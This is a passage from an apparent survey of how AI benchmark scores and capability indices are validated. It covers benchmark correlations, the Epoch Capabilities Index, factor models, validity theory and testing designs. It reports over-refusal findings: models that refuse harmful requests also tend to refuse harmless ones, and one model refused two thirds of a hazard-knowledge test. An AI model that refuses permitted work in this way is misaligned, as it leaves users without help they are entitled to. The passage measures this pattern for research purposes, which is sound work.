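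Desai and colleagues fitted two versions to each pair of benchmarks. One gave each model a single θ for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate θ for each. They hid 20% of the results and used AUROC to compare how well the two versions predicted them. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one.

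Suppose all the questions have a difficulty of 0. Model A has a θ of 1 on a reasoning benchmark and −1 on a knowledge benchmark, and model B has the reverse. With separate traits for the two benchmarks, the predicted chance of answering a reasoning question correctly is 73% for A and 27% for B, and the AUROC is 0.73. A single trait has to give both models a θ of 0, so every prediction is 50% and the AUROC is 0.5. Separate traits raise the AUROC by 0.23. If each model had the same θ on both benchmarks, separate traits would not raise it at all.

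The real gains were much smaller:

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUROC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Two for reasoning | 0.016 |
| Two for knowledge | 0.002 |
| One for reasoning, one for knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two for refusal | 0.021 |
| Two for over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One for refusal, one for over-refusal | 0.062 |

Using separate traits improved predictions more for two reasoning benchmarks than for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, the opposite of what one would expect from their labels. The order of these gains is more informative than their sizes, because the versions with and without separate traits both estimate how hard each question is. Difficulty alone can predict many of the answers, so even a real difference between traits may add little.

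### Safety benchmarks that disagree or track capability

Many of the correlations between safety benchmarks with the same label (refusal, safety detection or bias) were close to zero or negative. The average correlation was 0.29 lower for safety concepts than for capability concepts. Desai and colleagues note that a concept such as bias may have several parts that needn't correlate, so they don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. They give the example of the APGAR score for newborns, which combines five indicators that may be unrelated. This is a fair defence of the benchmarks, but it doesn't help a regulator who has only one bias score and wants to know how a model would do on another bias benchmark.

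Refusal and over-refusal scores had an average correlation of −0.42, so models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too. Researchers created over-refusal benchmarks to detect this pattern, and the result supports having both kinds of benchmark. But it is weaker evidence of two separate traits, because a single tendency to refuse would raise one score and lower the other. A shared-trait model can't represent an inverse relationship unless the researcher first reverses one set of scores. Desai and colleagues mention reversing scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour, but not for over-refusal.

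In 2024, Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score. A developer could therefore improve on such a benchmark without doing any safety work. The newer data show a similar pattern for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, whose benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with those for other safety concepts. The difference was only 0.04 on average, so capability predicted these scores about as well as another safety concept did.

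More capable models generally did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. This is unsurprising for WMDP, one of the unsafe-behaviour benchmarks, which consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. A model with more scientific knowledge will usually answer more of them correctly. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer, so its score reflects both its knowledge and its refusals.

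### Format against concept

To test for method effects, Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict the correlation between two reasoning, comprehension or refusal benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, free text with exact matching, and free text with a language-model judge. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between judged benchmarks and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058.

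This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because format and concept nearly coincide in these data. Every refusal benchmark except one used a language-model judge, while no reasoning or comprehension benchmark did, so the regression can't separate the two well. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test called SGBench-mcq, grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks rather than with the other refusal tests. This suggests that format matters, but it is only one benchmark. The comparison with three formats is more convincing, since reasoning benchmarks used both multiple choice and exact matching.

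The bias benchmarks allow a cleaner test because several of them report separate scores for gender and race. If these scores measured gender bias and racial bias, two benchmarks' gender scores should correlate more strongly than one benchmark's gender and race scores. Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher between scores for different groups on the same benchmark than between scores for the same group on different benchmarks.

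### A bias benchmark that tracks reasoning

BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes. One of them says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly, and accuracy doesn't distinguish between them. (BBQ also has a separate bias score, which developers report less often.)

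Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher for reasoning (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). An earlier factor analysis by Burnell and colleagues had also linked BBQ to reasoning, so Desai and colleagues had a reason to test this before they saw their own results. This result matters because BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark in their set that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

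DecodingTrust-Fair has a model predict people's incomes and compares the predictions across groups. Its correlation with knowledge was 0.14 higher than its correlation with bias, perhaps because a model with more knowledge of real income gaps reproduces them in its predictions. But Desai and colleagues chose this hypothesis after seeing the strong correlation in the same data, so its p-value of 0.002 overstates the evidence.

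Neither result proves that the benchmark measures the other concept. The bias benchmarks hardly agree with each other, so one of them can easily correlate more with something else than with the other bias benchmarks. For comparison, the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench fitted its own label much better than any of the three capability labels tested.

Most of these findings don't depend on a particular generation of models. Desai and colleagues split the models into those released before October 2024 and those released later, and eight of their nine main results held in both halves. The ninth, on how well OR-Bench fits its label, had the same direction but was no longer statistically clear with half the models.

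### How general ability hides specific abilities

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a general dimension of ability may drive performance on many benchmarks, and that their analysis doesn't remove it. This could make real differences between concepts hard to see. Suppose each score is the sum of general ability, an ability specific to the concept, and noise, and that their variances across models are G, S and E. The expected correlations are then

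Same concept = (G + S) / (G + S + E)

Different concepts = G / (G + S + E)

If S is 1 and E is 2, the correlations are 0.83 and 0.75 in a group of models that differ greatly in general ability (G = 9), and 0.50 and 0.25 in a group of models with similar general ability (G = 1). The specific abilities are equally real in both groups but much easier to detect in the second.

The 53 models range from tiny open models to frontier ones, so they resemble the first group. It is therefore safer to conclude that the abilities are hard to tell apart in this sample than that they are the same. Dividing the models by release date doesn't help, because each half still includes a wide range of models. Desai and colleagues suggest subtracting the general dimension from every benchmark and repeating the analysis. They excluded tasks that take more than one turn, so the results don't cover agents that write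 software over many steps.

### Extracting a common factor

A factor model can estimate such a dimension. Kearns gives the standard form, x = Lf + e, where x is an AI model's benchmark scores, f is its unobserved factors, L is the loadings, which measure how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor, and e is error.

In a one-factor model with standardised scores, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Suppose benchmarks 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.72, 1 and 3 have 0.63, and 2 and 3 have 0.56. The square of the first loading is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9, and the other two are 0.8 and 0.7. A fourth benchmark makes the model testable. If its loading is 0.6, its correlation with the third should be 0.42. If the observed correlation is 0.70, those two benchmarks share something that the single factor doesn't explain.

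The calculation doesn't show what the factor is. The factor might be reasoning ability, the amount of training data, or familiarity with multiple-choice tests. Researchers choose its name based on which benchmarks have high loadings and what else the factor correlates with.

Kearns reviews two attempts to do this. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac tried to apply factors from a theory of human intelligence to 591 models but could not get an acceptable fit. They settled on a general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores, and a narrower one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. They called the general factor "Artificial General Ability", after the *g* factor in human intelligence research.

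### Model size as a rival explanation

Kearns explains why such a factor can measure model size. People have no equivalent of a parameter count, so psychologists' factor models don't include one. Larger language models do better on almost everything, and a factor model that leaves out size will attribute this shared improvement to an ability.

The figures from the earlier studies support a milder version of this claim. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count, so size accounts for about half of its variance. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size explained 25% of the variance in the general factor. Parameter count leaves out how much data the developers used, so a better measure of scale might explain more. Even so, the general factor is not just a proxy for size, which leaves three quarters of its variance unexplained.

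Kearns also criticises a method from computer science. Ordinary scaling laws predict a model's performance from its size, data or computing power. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues replaced these inputs with "capability vectors", which they computed by principal component analysis, a method that summarises many scores with a few weighted sums. Principal component analysis has no error term, so if a model scores five points too high on a benchmark because of mistakes in the answer key, part of the excess is included in its estimated capability. The estimates can therefore fit the chosen benchmarks too closely and predict new ones less well. Kearns also notes that the largest component is another proxy for scale.

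Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, combines the two approaches. A model's size influences its capabilities, as in a scaling law, and its capabilities influence its scores with some error, as in a factor model. This approach removed the dominant factor and fitted the OpenLLM Leaderboard data better than the ordinary factor model on measures that penalise complexity. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitted set more accurately than the method based on scaling laws.

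The better predictions are the stronger evidence, because a dominant factor can disappear when its variation is simply attributed to something else. If large models really are better at reasoning, a factor that tracks size might still measure reasoning, just as a vocabulary test can be valid even though scores rise with age. The structured model attributes that shared variation to size by design. This suits someone studying why models of the same size differ, but someone choosing a model for a job wouldn't care where its ability came from. The approach is also harder to apply to the leading commercial models because data on their training computation is scarce, according to a comment under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

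### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model one number for general capability. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. Its main purpose is to compare models over long periods, which is hard to do with a single benchmark because old models score near zero on new benchmarks and new models score near 100% on old ones.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method, which adapts item response theory to whole benchmarks:

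Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The curve was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores that a full table would contain.

The method estimates missing scores by linking benchmarks through models tested on more than one. Suppose every benchmark has a slope of 0.1. Model J scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a medium one, so the medium one is 20 points harder. Model K scores 73% on the medium benchmark and 27% on a hard one. K is therefore 10 points more capable than J, and the hard benchmark is 20 points harder than the medium one. J was not tested on the hard benchmark, but its expected score there is 12%.

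Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to these two. This version includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%. It also estimates each benchmark's noise and gives each model a 90% credible interval, so Kearns's complaint about missing measurement error doesn't apply to it.

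Two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4) show what the slope does:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score for a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score for a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The index has no natural unit. Epoch AI says a value is abstract on its own, and publishes curves that convert it into an expected score on each benchmark. Nguyen and Fithian describe the missing unit as a drawback of combining so many benchmarks, whereas METR's horizon covers fewer tasks but has a unit that people understand.

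The spacing between models also depends on the formula. A forum post, *General capability*, compares this with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Under Epoch AI's curve, going from 90% to 98% on a benchmark requires the same increase in capability as going from 50% to about 84%. On a straight line, the second increase would be more than four times as large as the first. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about as well as the curve (R² of 0.868 against 0.864), so the data give little reason to prefer either spacing.

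### How the index depends on what goes into it

Ho and colleagues tested whether the trend depends on the choice of benchmarks by estimating it 100 times, each time with some benchmarks dropped at random. The median estimate of growth in the best models' capability was 0.54 units a year, close to the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. (These are units of the original scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.) Changing the benchmark that fixes the scale made little difference, but adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the growth rate to 0.42.

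They also checked whether developers had tuned their models to well-known benchmarks. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that at least one of eight AI companies had reported than on benchmarks none of them had reported. This difference, equal to about two and a half months of progress, was not statistically significant. Reporting a score is only a rough sign of tuning, so this test could miss a real effect.

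A change in the trend is harder to establish. The growth rate appeared to double in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, their test falsely detected it in 38% of cases on average. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by a similar factor at about the same time, which is better evidence than the test. *General capability* adds that people design benchmarks in response to the models they have, so benchmarks and models aren't independent.

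Rankings are more sensitive than the overall trend. In the 2025 data, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or about four months of progress. Companies' models also have different strengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted on the SWE-bench Verified coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models did better. An Epoch AI analysis of nearly the same data found a second dimension behind the scores, which it called "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

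The mix of benchmarks can determine which model ranks first. Suppose one model is 10 points ahead of another on coding and 5 points behind on vision, and every benchmark counts equally. The first model's average is 2.5 points higher with one benchmark of each kind, but 1.25 points lower with three vision benchmarks and one coding benchmark. Ho and colleagues note that even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, although the questions would be the same.

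*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of AI capability claims in academic papers, notes that the index uses each model's best result on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort. A model with more published runs therefore has more chances at a high score. *Frontier Lag* was able to replace the index with a rival from the company Artificial Analysis for 55% of the papers, and the direction of two of its main findings stayed the same.

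Other indices use different benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) starts its scale from ten that link older and newer models and can still separate recent ones. *Messier* (2026) fitted the simplest item response model to a different mix, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's across 74 models. This agreement is good evidence for a broad ordering, but if the scores are roughly normally distributed, the two indices would still order about one pair of models in six differently. *Messier* found almost the same correlation for programming and for mathematics separately.

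Within a single benchmark, the statistical model may have little effect on rankings. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) adapted the index to computer science research tasks, and the adapted index ranked agents almost exactly as their plain pass rates did. The method is most useful for comparing models that were tested on different benchmarks.

### What a general score predicts

Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe a model, but argue that it predicts a good deal. To test this on a measure outside the index, they used about 60% of the models in METR's data to relate capability to time horizon, then predicted the horizons of the rest. The predictions accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare, the median R² was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning it did worse than guessing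 the average, even though METR's tasks are mostly about software. A few benchmarks predicted horizons better than the index, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data.

Release dates probably account for part of the 0.85 correlation. Both measures have risen steeply over time, and almost any two that do so will correlate. A harder test would compare models released in the same few months, among which differences in specialisation would matter more.

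Ruan and colleagues computed capability vectors from only seven benchmarks and used weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do on complex tasks outside that set. The predictions were more accurate than those based on parameter count or training computation. They used three components, the first of which explained about 80% of the variation in scores, so the results support a small number of dimensions better than exactly one.

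The index also reflects more than training computation. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms alone would raise it by about 0.3 units a year, more than half of its total growth, without any increase in training computation. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, but an index that measured only training computation would not rise at all if that computation stayed the same.

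One way to represent specialisation while keeping the advantages of the index is to add dimensions. A four-axis version of the index, described in a LessWrong post, gives each model four abilities instead of one, mainly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so no single scale of difficulty suits both. For language models alone, whether more than one axis is worthwhile depends on the decision the index is used for. The index is a reasonable guide to how a new model will do on a broad mix of tests, but a poor way to choose between two similar models for programming, where it underrated Claude Sonnet 4.5 and overrated Gemini 2.0 Flash.

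## How a proxy metric can be validated

A capability index can predict a new model's scores on other tests even if nobody knows whether the index measures capability, scale or something else that rose over the same years. Some measurement theorists would say that nobody has validated such an index, while others would call it valid for certain uses. Their disagreement about what validation must show affects which experiments are worth running.

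### Causes and networks

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlation isn't enough. Among primary-school children, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both rise with age, but shoe size doesn't measure reading ability, because learning to read doesn't affect foot growth. Similarly, a language model's parameter count predicts its scores on many reasoning benchmarks but doesn't measure reasoning ability, because better reasoning doesn't increase the number of parameters.

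On this view, validity is a fact about the test, and validation is research into whether the test is valid. A test could therefore be valid before anyone had evidence for it, or invalid despite plenty of supporting evidence.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) doubts that this definition suits language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than just behave as if it reasons. Researchers who study models' internal workings have mostly explained narrow behaviour, such as how a model adds numbers or represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Defining a capability as the behaviour doesn't help, because success on one set of tasks doesn't cause success on another.

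The objection is weaker for dispersion. A model's probabilities over possible answers exist, and anyone running an open model can change them and check whether an entropy score changes too. The causal definition may therefore work for only some of the constructs in this field.

Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account, in which a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of stated relations that link constructs to each other and to things researchers can observe. For reasoning, Freiesleben starts from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used psychological theory that sorts human abilities into three levels. The bottom level contains narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism. The middle level contains broad capabilities, including reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The top level is a general factor that accounts for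 the correlations between the capabilities.

Freiesleben recommends writing down the network before building any benchmark. Researchers would then test models on several narrow tasks and combine the scores into a measure of reasoning. A benchmark of only mathematics problems would leave out much of reasoning, a fault psychologists call construct underrepresentation.

Borsboom has objected that relations alone can fix the meaning of few, if any, psychological terms. Freiesleben replies that psychologists struggle to give the same people dozens of tests, whereas running another benchmark on the same model is easy. But more benchmark results don't supply a theory of how a model's abilities relate. Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes people, and Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may have a different place among a language model's abilities. Ilić and Gignac's failed attempt to apply such a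 theory to language models suggests this difficulty is serious. If a reasoning test doesn't correlate with working memory as the theory predicts, either the test or the theory could be wrong.

### Arguments for a particular use

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, asks whether the conclusions people draw from a score are justified. An interpretive argument sets out the steps from the score to a conclusion or decision, and the assumptions behind them. A validity argument then gives the evidence that those steps are plausible. Kane worried that researchers told only to collect several kinds of evidence would collect the easiest kinds, so he wanted them to start with the assumptions most likely to be wrong. His later paper, *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, takes the same approach.

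Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply the approach to machine learning in four steps:

1. Define the inference that the benchmark scores should support.
2. List the conditions under which it would be valid.
3. Gather evidence for and against those conditions.
4. Narrow the inference to what the evidence supports, and check it again.

They summarise the logic as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that measurements of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply the inference I. One modest inference is that a model will do about as well on new questions from the same source as it did on the test. That inference is justified if there are enough test questions, they are drawn independently from one distribution, and they are independent of the model.

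Larger claims need more assumptions. Researchers have used ImageNet to argue that computers are getting better at classifying images in general. This claim requires evidence that the results carry over to other image sets and that those sets represent the broader task. In the Fragile Families Challenge, models predicted young people's life outcomes poorly. Some researchers asked whether such outcomes are fundamentally unpredictable, but a shortage of data or missing information about the participants could also explain the low scores.

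Kane's approach covers both what a score means and how people use it. Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that these are incompatible concerns and that calling both "validity" has slowed the field's progress. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the definition in the professional testing standards, which combines the two. For AI metrics, it helps to evaluate claims about meaning and use separately, because an entropy score might measure dispersion well but still be a bad way to decide which medical answers need no checking.

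Freiesleben objects that an argument about use gives little help in working out what the construct is. Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them, so the two approaches can be combined. Freiesleben and Zezulka also see no conflict with the causal view, which describes what must be true of a valid test but not how to assemble the evidence.

### Dependable rankings

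Someone choosing between two models may need only a ranking that holds beyond the benchmark, not a theory of reasoning. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has studied when benchmarks provide such a ranking. His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) discusses the usual complaints about benchmarks, such as that competition encourages developers to exploit quirks of the test data. In an article of the same title announcing the book, he accepts these complaints but argues that benchmarks have still driven progress. He considers rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks because they often carry over from one dataset to another, while accuracies don't, even when the datasets are similar.

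The best evidence comes from image classification. *ImageNot* (2024) trained the main ImageNet-era model designs from scratch on a dataset of noisy web material, built to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Hardt doesn't claim that language-model benchmarks are this dependable. Developers train models on different and often undisclosed data, so one model may have had more training relevant to a test than another. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, note that even benchmarks for similar skills give contradictory rankings. They propose giving every model the same task-specific training before the test, and report that this brings the rankings closer together. It also changes what the score measures, which is now how well a model performs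 after that training. This is more useful to a developer who plans to fine-tune the model than to someone who will use it unchanged.

Combining many tasks makes rankings less stable too. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third, and a leaderboard averages their ranks. A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weaker models join. They come third and fourth on the first two tasks, but both beat A on the third task, where B is still first. A's average becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead, although neither model's scores have changed.

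As models become more capable than the people who evaluate them, other models may have to grade them. Hardt warns that such judges are biased. When the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels. Hardt sees benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable," according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an introduction to an interview with him.

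A dependable ranking is useful, and researchers need to check for it, but it doesn't show what the metric measures. Ranking models by parameter count, for example, gives the same order every time, but that doesn't make parameter count a measure of uncertainty. A hospital that needs an error rate below 1% also can't learn from a ranking whether even the best model is good enough.

### Creating a known difference

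In an intervention test, researchers deliberately change the construct and check whether the proxy changes too. This is close to what the causal view requires, and it is much easier with AI models than with people because researchers can copy a model and change only one thing.

Suppose a researcher wants to test a score that should measure what a model hasn't learned. The researcher invents 200 facts about fictional towns, picks half of them at random, and trains a copy of the model on that half. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, write the effect of such a change as

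τ = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where ψ is the original way of training the model, y(a) is the outcome with the change and y(∅) is the outcome without it. Here the outcome is the average uncertainty score.

| Facts | Original model | Trained copy | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Not taught | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.05 |

The score fell by 0.30 on the taught facts and by 0.05 on the others, a difference of 0.25. The 0.05 fall can't come from learning the taught facts, and may reflect a general increase in confidence after training. Training more copies of the model on one, ten and a hundred descriptions of each town would show whether the score falls steadily as the model learns more.

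Passing the test is good evidence that the proxy responds to the construct, but not that it responds only to the construct. In Mucsányi and colleagues' experiment, for example, more training data lowered the estimates of both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The researcher therefore also needs to track a measure of a related construct.

A failed test may mean that the proxy is poor or that the intervention didn't work. If the trained copy can't answer questions about the towns, a constant uncertainty score isn't evidence against the metric. Checking first whether the intervention worked, separately from the proxy, helps researchers interpret the result.

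Researchers may also replace the intervention they care about with one that is easier to run. König and colleagues call this substitute a proxy treatment. For example, privacy researchers often fine-tune a model on the same data several times to study how much of it would leak from pre-training, the main stage of training, where the model sees most data only once. Repetition increases leakage, and models typically forget examples they saw early in a single pass. The substitute therefore tends to overestimate the risk, and developers who rely on it may accept a worse model in exchange for privacy protection they didn't need.

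The test with fictional towns has the same weakness, since a model may handle facts learned in brief fine-tuning differently from facts learned in pre-training. Training a model from scratch would be more convincing, but is usually too expensive for large models. Researchers could at least do it with small models, though the results might not carry over to large ones.

### Changing something irrelevant

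An invariance test checks whether a proxy stays stable when the construct it is meant to measure hasn't changed. The researcher lists changes that should not affect the construct, such as rewording a question or reordering the options, and decides in advance how large a shift in the proxy would matter. The researcher then applies the changes and compares the scores with those from repeated runs of the original questions, because some variation will occur anyway.

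Finding no statistically significant difference doesn't show that two formats give similar accuracy. Suppose a model answers 200 questions in one format and then in an equivalent one. In the second format, 12 right answers become wrong and 8 wrong ones become right, so accuracy drops by two points, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 6.4 points to a gain of 2.4. If the researcher had decided to tolerate changes of up to four points, this result would be inconclusive, because the interval includes larger drops. With 2,000 questions and the same proportions, the interval would run from a drop of 3.4 points to a drop of 0.6. The drop would then be statistically significant but within the four-point tolerance.

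A larger change in the score means that the proxy measures something besides the construct, or that the edit wasn't irrelevant. Adding a colon to a prompt surely leaves the question the same, but a new wording may remove an ambiguity or make the problem easier. People who haven't seen the results can judge whether two versions mean the same thing. The scoring also needs checking, since Hua and colleagues found that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts came from how researchers had scored the answers.

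Passing an invariance test is weak evidence on its own. A model that always states a confidence of 0.7 passes every such test, because its score never changes. Passing becomes informative when the same proxy has also responded to a real difference in what it is meant to measure.

### Crossing constructs with methods

Campbell and Fiske's design is the main check for a method effect. Most AI researchers who use it have applied it to existing benchmarks, where format and subject are hard to separate, as with Desai and colleagues' refusal benchmarks.

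A researcher who builds the tests can avoid this problem by writing some questions that test reasoning and others that test knowledge, and preparing each one in both multiple-choice and free-text form. Before running the tests, the researcher states the expected pattern, which is that two tests of reasoning should correlate more strongly with each other than a test of reasoning does with a test of knowledge. Reasoning and knowledge may also correlate, and under Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory they should do so positively.

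General ability can hide this difference, so it helps to compare models of similar size or to adjust for size. Suppose two reasoning tests correlate 0.80 with each other, and one of them correlates 0.75 with a knowledge test. All three also correlate 0.85 with model size. The partial correlation, which removes the part that size can explain, is

(r − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²)

where r is the original correlation. It gives 0.28 for the two reasoning tests and 0.10 for reasoning and knowledge. The original correlations are almost the same, while the adjusted ones show a clearer difference. They are also less precise, and with a few dozen models the gap between them could easily be noise. The adjustment may also remove part of the construct, so both sets of figures are worth reporting.

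Passing the test makes it less likely that the scoring format explains the agreement. If the test fails, the pattern of correlations can help guide what to do next. If scores cluster by format, the next step is to change the format. If all the scores correlate equally, the constructs may not be separate in these models, or the models may differ so much in general ability that other differences are hidden.

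### Predicting results for new models

The proxy should also predict something its designers didn't use to build it. For a coding benchmark, this might be how often programmers accept a model's changes to real projects. The researcher chooses the metric and the prediction formula in advance, waits for new models, then compares the predictions with the actual results. Waiting matters because anyone who can see the results can keep adjusting the metric until it fits them.

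The proxy also has to predict the outcome better than a simple alternative, such as the model's release date. König and colleagues point out that calendar time is a common confounder, since newer models differ from older ones in their design and in their training data, which developers increasingly tune towards benchmark tasks. Suppose that release date alone explains 75% of the variation in the outcome, and that date and benchmark score together explain 85%. The score then accounts for two fifths of what the date leaves unexplained, which is useful but much less impressive than 85%.

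New frontier models are the hardest test of a proxy metric, and often the most important. Running a full benchmark can be expensive, so some researchers run a small part of it and estimate the rest. König and colleagues call such an estimate a proxy outcome, and they cite work in which these estimates failed for the best-performing models. Someone using these estimates to find the best model could miss it, even if they were accurate for most of the others.

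A metric may also fail to predict an outcome because the outcome was measured badly. For example, programmers might accept a change because it looks tidy, or reject a correct one because they don't trust AI. A successful prediction supports using the metric for that purpose, but doesn't establish what the metric measures.

### Trying every defensible specification

The results of the tests above depend on choices about prompts, scoring and data. A specification is one complete set of these choices, and specification-curve analysis computes the result under every defensible set. Social scientists use it to check whether a conclusion depends on choices that another researcher could reasonably have made differently.

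To begin the analysis, the researcher lists the choices, before looking at the results if possible. The researcher then removes options that are plainly wrong and combinations that amount to the same calculation. Next, the researcher computes the result for every remaining combination, sorts the results from lowest to highest to form the curve, and marks the choices behind each point.

Suppose models P and Q take a science test that can be run with three reasonable prompts, two scoring rules (exact match and a language-model judge) and two question sets (the full set and one without questions whose answer keys look doubtful). This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 specifications. The table shows P's accuracy minus Q's, in percentage points.

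| Prompt | Exact match, all questions | Exact match, doubtful ones removed | Judge, all questions | Judge, doubtful ones removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | +6 | +5 | +2 | +1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +4 | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| Worked examples | +5 | +3 | +1 | −1 |

In order, the gaps in points are −2, −1, −1, +1, +1, +2, +2, +3, +4, +5, +5 and +6. P leads in nine of the 12 specifications and Q in three, with a median gap of two points in P's favour. A paper that used only the top-left specification would have reported a six-point lead for P, the largest gap of the 12.

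The choices marked for each specification are more informative than the share of specifications in which P leads (75%). P leads in all six that use exact match, by an average of 4.2 points. In the six that use the judge, each model leads in three and the average gap is zero. The disagreement is therefore mostly about scoring, and a researcher could resolve much of it by having people grade some of the answers. If exact match is rejecting Q's correct answers because of their wording, the fair conclusion is that the models are about equal.

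The 75% share isn't the probability that P is better, either. The 12 specifications reuse the same questions and many of the same answers, so they aren't independent experiments. The share also depends on which specifications are included. Adding another word-matching rule that favoured P in all six of its specifications would raise P's share to 15 of 18, or 83%, without adding much evidence.

To test whether chance could explain the gap, the researcher can randomly swap the two models' results on some of the questions, recompute all 12 gaps, and repeat this a thousand times. Each question's results are swapped in every specification, which preserves the correlations between specifications. If 300 of the thousand shuffles gave a median gap of at least two points in either direction, chance could easily produce a median gap of two points.

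Variations that change the construct being measured belong on separate curves. For example, letting the models use a search engine changes the construct from what they know to what they can find out. If model P leads without search and model Q leads with it, both results may be right, and averaging them would hide the difference.

### When every specification shares a flaw

If a result holds across all specifications, it doesn't depend on the choices that varied, but it could still reflect an error that all the specifications share. Suppose some of the test questions had been in P's training data, and this added seven points to its score under every prompt, scoring rule and question set. The gaps in the table would then run from +5 to +13, and P would lead in all 12 specifications even though its real advantage was no larger.

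The same can happen with uncertainty scores. A researcher might vary the number of samples, the temperature and the method of grouping answers by meaning, but every version of the score would be low for a misconception that the model always repeats.

Detecting a shared flaw requires evidence without that flaw. New questions written after P's training ended could reveal the effect of leaked questions, and answers that people have checked could reveal repeated misconceptions. An analysis with four varied specifications, one of which uses new data, may therefore be more informative than one with hundreds that all reuse the old data.

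### What to report

The review by Bean and colleagues ends with eight recommendations for benchmark designers, among them to define the phenomenon, prepare for contamination, analyse errors and justify construct validity. A short standard for reporting a proxy metric could combine them with the tests above:

- Define the construct and name the nearest construct that the metric should not measure.
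- State the conclusion or decision that the score should support, and the assumption most likely to be wrong.
- Publish the questions where possible, along with the prompts, settings, scoring rule and method of aggregation, and explain whether the models could have seen the questions in training.
- Report a test that changed the construct and a test that changed something irrelevant, with the expected result of each fixed in advance.
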